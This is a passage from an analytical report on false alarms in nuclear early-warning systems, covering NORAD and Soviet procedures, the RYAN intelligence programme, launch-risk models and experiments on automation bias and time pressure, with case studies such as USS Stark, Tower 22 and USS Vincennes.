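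The rule's weak point is that it gives strategic intelligence the same weight as a radar report. A radar that confirms a satellite report does so within minutes and places the missiles in roughly the same area. Strategic intelligence can stay positive for weeks, and it shows only that an attack is more likely than usual. During that time, any serious false alarm from one kind of sensor would meet the rule. Blair's words "in effect" suggest that he was summarising what NORAD did and had no written formula to quote.

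According to Blair, NORAD also considered sabotage and jamming serious enough threats to justify treating an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a positive sign of attack. Under the two-of-three rule, officers could therefore in principle have reached high confidence that an attack was under way even though no sensor had detected a missile.

An outage is some evidence of an attack, since an attacker would have good reason to blind the defender first. But sensors also fail on their own. Suppose that unexplained outages happen once a month and that an attacker would be certain to cause one. An outage in the crisis month would then raise the probability of an attack from 0.3 per cent to about 9 per cent. The outage would also remove a sensor that might have exposed a false alarm.

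Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes how such a case might unfold. A Russian satellite detects flares near the American missile fields, then is hit by orbital debris and goes silent. No other Russian satellite can see the area, and one of the northern radars has been failing its reliability tests. Officers have to decide whether the satellite saw missiles, a gas fire or sunlight on clouds, and whether somebody destroyed it. In a crisis, they would have to do so while their leaders already expected an attack.

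Russian procedures contain similar provisions. Barrett and colleagues cite a description of Russian doctrine under which, in a crisis, Russia can consider a first strike if an adversary attacks key parts of its early-warning or command system. Officers can also send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, but they may then apply stricter criteria for identifying targets and track them for longer, which partly makes up for the missing satellite data.

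American rules for releasing warnings of shorter-range missiles also relax in a crisis, when the site commander may let an operator press the release button once instead of twice. Hayes points out that pressing twice is different from the two-person rule. The same operator presses both times while looking at the same display, so the second press helps prevent accidental releases but does little to correct a mistaken judgement. Dropping it therefore weakens the check much less than dropping a second sensor would, but it makes accidental reports more likely when the forces that receive them are most ready to act.

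### RYAN and the manufacture of evidence

If strategic intelligence is to count as much as radar data, it matters how analysts produce it. In 1981, Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, describes the effort, called RYAN or VRYAN from the Russian words for a (surprise) nuclear missile attack. It included a computer model and a worldwide search for warning signs.

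*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified report to the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a model for comparing Soviet and American power. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed it in the mid-1970s. The model used 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to score Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at a score of 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

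This score compared Soviet and American strength and did not measure the probability of an attack. The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it became decisively superior, so a weaker Soviet economy would register as a greater danger of war, whatever American leaders intended. The report also repeats a claim, whose source remains censored, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that Soviet leaders had based any contingency plans on the model, and could not tell how much it influenced them.

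The search for warning signs had a different flaw, which Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, called "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, recounts that Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. If officers are equally likely to send such reports whether or not an attack is coming, the reports have a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of an attack. A reader in Moscow who forgot why the reports had been written would have mistaken them for confirmation from many sources.

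By the mid-1980s, the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, some of which concerned activity in the White House car park. With a list that long, some signs will always be present. If each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a harmless month, about 15 would appear each month on average. Analysts would need to know that normal level to recognise an abnormal one. Fischer found no sign that they had ranked the indicators, weighted them or set a total that would predict an attack. The KGB and its East German partner, the Stasi, also counted some defensive measures as threats. NATO had crisis procedures for detecting a Soviet bloc attack in time to defend against it, and the two services declared that NATO could use the same procedures to prepare its own attack.

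Some of the people involved saw the problem. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived" by faulty indicators. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, wrote that analysts must keep asking whether events amounted to a crisis.

Accounts differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were. The Advisory Board concluded that key leaders believed American superiority might lead to a sudden attack, and in 1997 Fischer also thought the fear was closer to genuine than to propaganda. After reading the East German files, he took a more moderate view. Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman who launched RYAN, had told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. The last KGB chairman later dismissed the programme as "window dressing". The moderate view is well supported because it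 draws on private conversations between senior officials, whereas Gordievsky mainly saw the instructions sent to London. But most of the East German documents date from 1984 or later, so they reveal less about the tensest months of 1983.

The danger from RYAN was indirect. Petrov used political judgement to reject a false alarm, and his superiors could have done the same, but their leaders' judgement was partly formed by alarming reports that Moscow had asked for. None of these works describes a warning officer who believed a false alarm because of RYAN.

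### When one alert confirms another

A government that receives a doubtful warning may raise the readiness of its forces while it checks. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the other side may detect the change and take its own precautions, which then seem to confirm the original false alarm.

Suppose that an adversary would visibly raise its readiness before 90 per cent of attacks but does so on only 2 per cent of peaceful days. Seeing this after the crisis alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 31 to 95 per cent. Now suppose that the defender has just sent its bomber crews to their aircraft, and that a peaceful adversary would respond by visibly raising its readiness 80 per cent of the time. The same observation would then raise the probability only to 34 per cent. An officer who does not know what their own side's forces have just done, or does not think of it,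 could easily use 95 per cent when 34 per cent is correct.

Part of this sequence took place in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The RYAN catalogue later listed some of what happened in and around the exercise as signs of war, including large troop flights and changes in communications. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The alert is better documented than the reasons for it, and historians disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to believing that the exercise was cover for an attack.

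The American officers in charge saw evidence of the alert and did not respond. The Advisory Board thought this reduced the danger, but noted that the officers had acted "correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid. Barrett calls the episode a one-sided crisis because only one side perceived it as a crisis. Ignoring an adversary's alert prevents the two sides from frightening each other further, but it would leave forces exposed if the alert were the start of a real attack.

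### Two estimates of the danger

Researchers have twice used NORAD's false-alarm records to estimate how dangerous a crisis would be. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps between an alarm and a launch. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and saw evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them into that policy. Assuming it did, they calculated that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

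In an interview in Banner's *Untrustworthy PALS* (1986), Wallace cited NORAD figures showing hundreds of false alarms a year, about one of them extremely serious. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had kept both sides on alert for 30 days. Wallace thought that with short-range missiles nearby, leaders might have less than a minute to decide, and that a person with so little time would do no better than a computer.

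If serious alarms occur once a year on average, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis is only about 8 per cent, so the 50 per cent figure must depend on lesser alarms that officers cannot resolve in time. At 255 a year, the highest rate in the American records, about 21 lesser alarms would occur during the crisis. If officers failed to resolve one in 30 of them before the deadline, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm would be about 50 per cent.

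Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such crises occur, so their result is not a 50 per cent chance of war in any given year. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of launch on warning. For the Soviet side, that assumption conflicts with Podvig's evidence that the leadership would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, went further and estimated a yearly risk. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. For each kind of false alarm, the calculation is in essence:

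mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that officers pass the alarm to leaders × chance that leaders launch

For a crisis, they also included minor alarms that officers had not resolved when the decision time ran out. They put the chance of this at e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time officers need to resolve an alarm. If officers need 3.5 minutes on average and have about 20 minutes, as might be the case for land-based missiles, roughly 1 alarm in 300 remains unresolved. If officers have only 3.25 minutes, as might be the case for submarine missiles, about 40 per cent of alarms remain unresolved.

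Barrett and colleagues did not know the true value of most inputs, so they gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year, each country | 43 to 255 minor; none or two serious | American records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent, most likely 2 | One to three crises in 50 years |
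| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch on a grave false alarm, low tension | One in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a grave false alarm, crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent | No cases |
| Share of alarms that indicate land-based missiles | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent | Judgement |

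The average result was a 2 per cent yearly chance that one country would launch because of a false alarm. The median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in quiet times, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk in the main version, even though, with the chosen inputs, the two countries are in crisis for only about 14 hours a year on average. The figures also imply roughly one mistaken launch for every two or three crises. That rate seems high, but most of the inputs are based on a single crisis, which is not enough to rule it out.

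The least certain inputs concern how people would behave. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch on a false alarm in a crisis, so the range used is 0 to 100 per cent. The estimate for quiet times depends entirely on the Norwegian rocket, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a case in which a leader considered launching and decided against it. Podvig doubts that the alarm got that far. Without that case, their method would have no example of restraint, and the average chance of a launch would rise from one in three to one in two.

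The alarm rates are real counts, but they were about 30 years old when Barrett and colleagues used them, and the model applies the American figures to Russia as well. It also assumes that false alarms are as frequent in a crisis as in peacetime. If the extra military activity in a crisis causes more of them, the result is too low.

Barrett and colleagues checked their estimate against history. Thirty-seven years without a mistaken launch would justify rejecting an average estimate above 8 per cent a year. Their estimate passes this test, but almost any lower one would too. They note that Hellman independently estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because they took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman. They advise readers to give the ranges and trends more weight than any single figure.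 The model is useful mainly for showing which unknowns matter most, including the decision time and the chance that a leader would launch.

### Present American, Chinese and Russian postures

American forces can launch before impact, but the president may choose to wait. Richter and Tom write in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that the United States still requires dual phenomenology before a retaliatory launch. Blair described commanders accepting one source in a crisis, but it is not public whether they still would. Barrett and colleagues suggest that defence planners may deliberately leave such matters unclear to complicate an adversary's plans.

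China is developing a similar ability. In December 2025, the US Department of Defense assessed that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles and enable an "early-warning counterstrike", launched before the first enemy warhead explodes. China therefore has both kinds of sensor needed for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom think it probably lacks a rule that both must agree. Chinese military writers emphasise speed, and many researchers want to combine the data from all sensors into a single assessment. An officer who sees only that assessment may not be able to tell whether the two kinds of sensor agreed or one outweighed the other.

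Some Chinese experts are openly worried about false alarms. In 2021 a writer in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely, which Richter and Tom read as indirect criticism of China's own policy. Engineers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards. However, a confirmation rule could exist without appearing in journals, and they acknowledge that secrecy makes any judgement about China's rules uncertain.

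Russia's published 2020 doctrine provided for nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024, the government extended this provision to a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which covers aircraft and cruise missiles. Podvig notes that the doctrine does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear. More kinds of warning could therefore lead to a nuclear response, and Podvig is less confident that Russia can detect a massive air attack than that it can detect a ballistic missile launch.

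Podvig also argues that a declared option need not be the preferred one. Russia may have published it to make an attacker less certain of success. He thinks the conditions that led Soviet planners to wait for explosions still hold, so the basic procedure has probably stayed the same. He infers this from Soviet practice and acknowledges that Russia has the technical means to launch on warning. He considers US–Russian hostility more intense than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. He sees some evidence that the danger has made all sides more cautious, but still thinks a catastrophic misunderstanding is more likely than it has been for decades.

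## How far operators trust the machine: the experiments

Officers rejected the false attack warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but these cases are too few to show how often people would accept such a warning. In an experiment, a researcher can give hundreds of people the same wrong answer from a machine and count how many accept it.

Most of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to overlook what it does not flag, instead of weighing the other evidence. Psychologists call following wrong advice an error of commission, which in a warning centre could mean believing a false alarm. They call overlooking something because the machine gave no alert an error of omission, which could mean missing an attack. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

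### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a military plausibility check. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, each had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

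The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. They came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had used that survey to study who relies on AI advice.

In the easier rounds, the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures are percentages of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as practice scores.

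They suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. With only two possible answers, many of the civilians were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust the machine more often than they trust it wrongly. The 45 per cent is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about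 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, which is nearly all of them.

In the larger survey, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the peak does not show that people with some background made the most mistakes. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, but that analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a peak in the middle.

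### When the machine gives no alert

The aircraft experiments cannot measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Experiments in flight simulators can measure these errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. The students without the computer did better, even though it was very reliable.

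*Automation* reports a comparison of people with and without an automated aid who faced exactly the same events. The errors of omission came from having the aid, not from general carelessness. People with the aid did modestly better on events that it handled correctly. Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. A rare failure in a nuclear warning system could outweigh years of small gains.

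Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in modern cockpits, with opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

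Some of the pilots later "remembered" seeing signs they had expected but that had never appeared. An officer in a warning centre might likewise honestly report that another display had confirmed an attack when it had not. Such false memories are also a reason for caution about what Petrov and other officers recalled years later.

Experience does not reliably protect people from over-relying on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one experiment in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. One possible reason is that experienced people have learned to recognise a wrong answer, but have also spent years working with equipment that usually raises an alarm when it should.

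### What haste changes

Time pressure could make people follow the machine more, or just make them worse at the task. The aircraft studies cannot separate these effects because the time limit and the difficulty of the images changed together.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied only the time pressure. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. In an experiment with 316 people, some had a 60-second timer for each puzzle and others had no timer. The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best 0.5.

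| Help from the AI | Average score, without and with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Wrong or second-best advice followed, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

When rushed, people without help became much less accurate, and people who saw the advice first followed more of the bad advice. This second group's average score barely fell, because most of the advice was good. People who answered before seeing the advice also followed more of the bad advice, but the increase was smaller and may have been due to chance.

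An earlier experiment with 159 people found no clear effect of time pressure. Reliance on poor advice rose only from 51 to 56 per cent when people worked against a timer. The timer appeared and disappeared every five minutes, and people who had worked against it kept hurrying after it was gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

Medical specialists showed a more limited effect. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an error of commission when an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold used in genetic testing, then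 moved to the wrong side after wrong advice.

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. The experts moved closer to the AI's figure when hurried, with their average rising from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. In the cases where wrong advice had overturned a correct judgement, the average error was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it, but this difference is weak evidence because there were only 19 cases in each group.

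The AI's advice improved the experts' estimates on average, but in the threshold classifications it corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

Other experiments support both effects. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in simulated drone images. Hurried participants depended more on an automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was very reliable and worsened them when it was not. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a simulated missile-strike planning task and found that people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not clearly change how they solved the problem. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people accepted or rejected advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They made worse choices when they had 12 seconds than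 when they had 25.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found a similar pattern with advice from generative AI. The advice improved accuracy, but time pressure still made people worse at deciding when to rely on the AI. It also lowered accuracy slightly, which the study attributes to rushing.

Some experiments, however, have found that people rely less on automation under time pressure, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Whether people make their own judgement before seeing the advice may explain part of the conflict. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people formed their own answer before receiving advice. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the advice less. In a pair of luggage-screening experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. The shorter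 limit harmed their performance when the automated advice came first, but not when they inspected the bag before seeing the advice.

These results are consistent with the idea that hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have, whether it came from the machine or from their own judgement. In a warning centre, the machine's attack classification normally comes first.

The harm from following the machine more closely also depends on how often it is right. In the alien experiment, the AI was mostly correct, so following it more closely did little harm. In the worked example of a nuclear alarm in ordinary times, only about 1 alarm in 2,700 was real, so the same shift would almost always be a mistake. A crew facing a real missile campaign, by contrast, may lose valuable time by doubting an alarm that is probably true.

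### Missing what hardly ever appears

Attacks are rare, and people are poor at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage for dangerous items. People were four times as likely to miss a dangerous item when 1 per cent of bags contained one as when 50 per cent did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a baggage-screening video game. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

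Trained professionals also show this rare-target effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards became rare.

Some of the increase in misses is a reasonable response. If a target becomes less common and each mistake is as harmful as before, Bayes' rule requires stronger evidence before anyone reports one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a change in how much evidence people demand. But people also answer too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes searchers who get into the habit of reporting that nothing is there and respond before they have looked properly.

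The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Neither of these two methods helped people find more of the rare targets. Higher stakes may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets made people faster and more accurate at finding rare ones, but a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward.

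In missile warning, the rare-target effect matters most where people examine sensor data themselves, because nobody has to search for a target once a computer has raised an alarm. The crew at Buckley sees missiles regularly, so launches in general are not rare targets for it, but a nuclear missile heading for North America would be. The video-game players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared, which suggests that practice with common missiles may not fully prepare a crew for a kind of attack it has never seen.

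### Confident answers and base rates

The rare-target experiments show that people adjust to a base rate (how common something is) when they experience it themselves, but do much worse when they are only told it. In textbook problems that give both the frequency of a disease and the accuracy of a test, people tend to underweight the frequency. An officer who has watched hundreds of harmless detections may therefore start from a sensible estimate of how likely an attack is, without doing any arithmetic. But nobody has that kind of experience of the months when an attack is most likely, so in a crisis the officer has to depend on other people's estimates.

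A machine that is presented as reliable can be harder to question. Kahn and colleagues attributed some advice to a source with "extensive testing and training" and the rest to one still under test. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with the well-tested source and 4.6 per cent with the other, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. A good test record would be a sound reason to trust real equipment, but in the experiment the two sources were equally likely to be right.

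An officer should still respond to a well-tested system as the cadets did, provided the tests covered the situation at hand. The 99.9 per cent certainty reported when the Thule radar detected the moon was not backed by tests that covered that situation. Checking aircraft shapes against a guide also involves no base rate, so the aircraft experiments do not show whether an officer would weigh a low prior probability of attack against a confident attack classification.

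People may also give a machine more weight when it agrees with what they already believe. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the pathology experiment for cases in which an expert working alone had made a poor estimate. When the AI's figure was close to that estimate and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, and the expert's own figure had 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Time pressure seemed to weaken this pattern.

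These weights are uncertain because, when the two figures are nearly the same, a statistical model can hardly separate their effects on the final answer. If the effect is real, it would matter most in a crisis. An officer who already expects an attack would give too much weight to an alarm that matches that expectation, and could count the same expectation twice.

### After many false alarms

Crews that see many false alarms have the opposite problem of trusting the machine too little, because people quickly lose trust in a machine that makes mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which distrust of an AI grew after a failure even when the system was normally very reliable. Swaroop and colleagues made their AI's first two recommendations correct because earlier work had shown that a few early errors could leave people distrustful.

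A machine's errors also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This finding supports Podvig's view of why Soviet operators doubted their alarms.

Trusting an alarm less after false alarms is partly a good use of evidence, but it becomes dangerous when people also stop checking. An officer who thinks an alarm is probably false can still discover a real attack by telephoning the radar site. That chance is lost when a sailor switches off a noisy alarm, as happened before the Iraqi attack off Bahrain in 1987.

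The experimental evidence is weaker here than for automation bias. In these studies, people usually spend less than an hour receiving advice on a task they are already doing. A warning officer may see thousands of routine detections over the years between serious alarms, and how trust changes over that time is much less certain.

### How well the results apply to warning crews

Professional skill seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Rosbach and colleagues (2026) found that pathologists relied less on the AI when they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. But the cadets were students in an introductory international relations course, and none of these participants was a missile-warning officer on duty.

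The stakes were also tiny. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark, and the people treating aliens earned $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group. An officer who thinks millions of lives may depend on the answer will probably try harder. The officer may also be more afraid of dismissing a real attack. The experiments hardly reproduce that pressure, since a cadet could reject the AI's advice without penalty.

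Teams should do better than individuals, but only if their members judge separately. If three officers each had the cadets' 8.3 per cent chance of accepting wrong advice and judged independently, all three would accept it about once in 1,750 cases. If they watched the same display and heard each other's opinions, their errors would tend to coincide, and the chance of all three accepting it could be almost as high as for one person. The pairs of searchers did no better than individuals at finding rare targets, so a second person does not always help.

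Perhaps the largest difference is in how people can check the machine. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture showed everything a cadet needed. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their main analysis because a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to verify. Warning officers are often in that position, since they cannot see a missile and must ask another sensor crew. Rosbach and colleagues note that difficulty checking a machine's output may itself contribute to automation bias. If so, the cadets' 8.3 per cent may be too low for an officer who has only the display and too high for one who has time to telephone a radar site.

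Individuals also differ in how far they rely on the machine. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would rely too much on the AI in the second half, but personality questionnaires did not predict this to a statistically significant degree. The people who relied on the AI less scored higher than either the AI alone or people working without it, while those who relied on it more did not. An average error rate can therefore hide large differences between the officers on a shift. In air defence, where a crew may have no time to consult anyone else, the result may depend on which officer is at the console. Air defence crews have made the mistake of trusting the machine too much and also of trusting it too little. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* links automation bias to the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, while Kahn and colleagues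 say the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 because its crew rejected correct information from the ship's computer.

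## Air-defence crews with seconds to decide

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates were practising on a mobile radar at Opana, on the north coast of Oahu, when it picked up what looked like more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away. One of them, Joseph Lockard, had never seen such a large group. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts that he tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact. Headquarters told him the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers, but they were Japanese and attacked Pearl Harbor about 50 minutes later.

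The privates had checked whether the radar was reliable, and it was. The officer who took their call considered whether an attack made sense and attributed the echo to a flight of B-17s due from California that morning. It was a reasonable guess, but that flight had only about a dozen aircraft, and nobody compared its size with the size of the echo. The crew knew how many aircraft they had detected, but the officer later testified that they had not told him.

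### Other attacks that crews dismissed

The crew of the frigate USS Stark had about an hour's notice of the Iraqi jet that attacked them off Bahrain on 17 May 1987. An American radar aircraft had reported it flying down the Gulf, and the crew tracked it too. Iraqi pilots often flew that way to attack tankers trading with Iran and had left American warships alone, so the crew expected this jet to pass. It turned towards them instead. They radioed their first challenge at about the time the pilot fired the first of two Exocet missiles. The crew never fired back, and the ship's automatic close-in gun was still on standby.

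Besides the silenced alarm described earlier, the crew's main mistake was to keep assuming that the jet would not attack because it was Iraqi, even after it turned towards the ship. Past flights were good evidence that an Iraqi jet would probably not attack, but the turn should have changed their estimate, because an attacker was much more likely to make it than a pilot passing by. The Navy's inquiry held the captain and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons responsible.

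On 28 January 2024, a cheap drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation, which describes increasingly specific warnings over about 90 minutes. Just after 4 a.m., the base received a report that local militias had posted plans for a drone attack on social media, and the second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant". At 5:31, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team was watching an American drone come in to land, and the base's surveillance camera was pointed at the same drone. Nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat or told people to take cover, and it exploded four minutes later.

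The operators told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. Their radar did not classify objects as drones, so they had no attack classification to accept or reject. Twelve-hour shifts had also worn them out. Because an enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge that night, the crew "did not feel fully empowered" to make important decisions. Investigators thought the attackers might have timed the strike for the landing. Commanders above the base shared the blame because they had turned down its requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down.

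The crew did not need to be sure of an attack to sound the alarm. If failing to warn the base (M) is 500 times as bad as waking it for nothing (F), the formula p > F / (F + M) gives a threshold of about 0.2 per cent. With an unidentified object flying towards the base 90 minutes after a specific threat, the probability of an attack was easily higher than that. Soldiers would eventually ignore frequent needless alarms, so each one does more harm than an hour of lost sleep, but nothing suggests that Tower 22 had reached that point.

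Better judgement does not help a crew whose sensors have detected nothing. In the 2026 war with Iran, a drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The radar never detected the drone, according to the Army review described in Times Republican's *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

*Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that operators who are caught off guard tend to take their surprise as a sign that the equipment is faulty, even when it is working. American nuclear exercises usually begin with weeks of fictional political tension, so crews rarely practise for an attack that comes without such a build-up. An enemy could exploit this by provoking false alarms until operators stopped reporting them, or by persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite.

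The same article describes how designers can make a machine dismiss genuine detections. If ground software reports a nuclear explosion only when several sensors agree, each extra sensor it requires lowers the chance that it will report a real one. If each sensor independently detects 90 per cent of explosions, two sensors will both detect 81 per cent, and three will all detect 73 per cent. People who work on the system call this "the silent sensor syndrome". One of the article's two writers managed research on these sensors and was arguing for giving them higher priority, but the arithmetic is correct.

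### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, just over a year after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew had been expecting an attack. Intelligence reports had placed Iranian F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas and warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. A crew member checked a schedule of civil airliners but did not find the flight, perhaps partly because it had left nearly half an hour late. The ship also used identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends an aircraft a coded radio signal and reads its automatic reply. One sailor reported a reply associated with F-14s. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William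 Fogarty thought the sailor might have picked up a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

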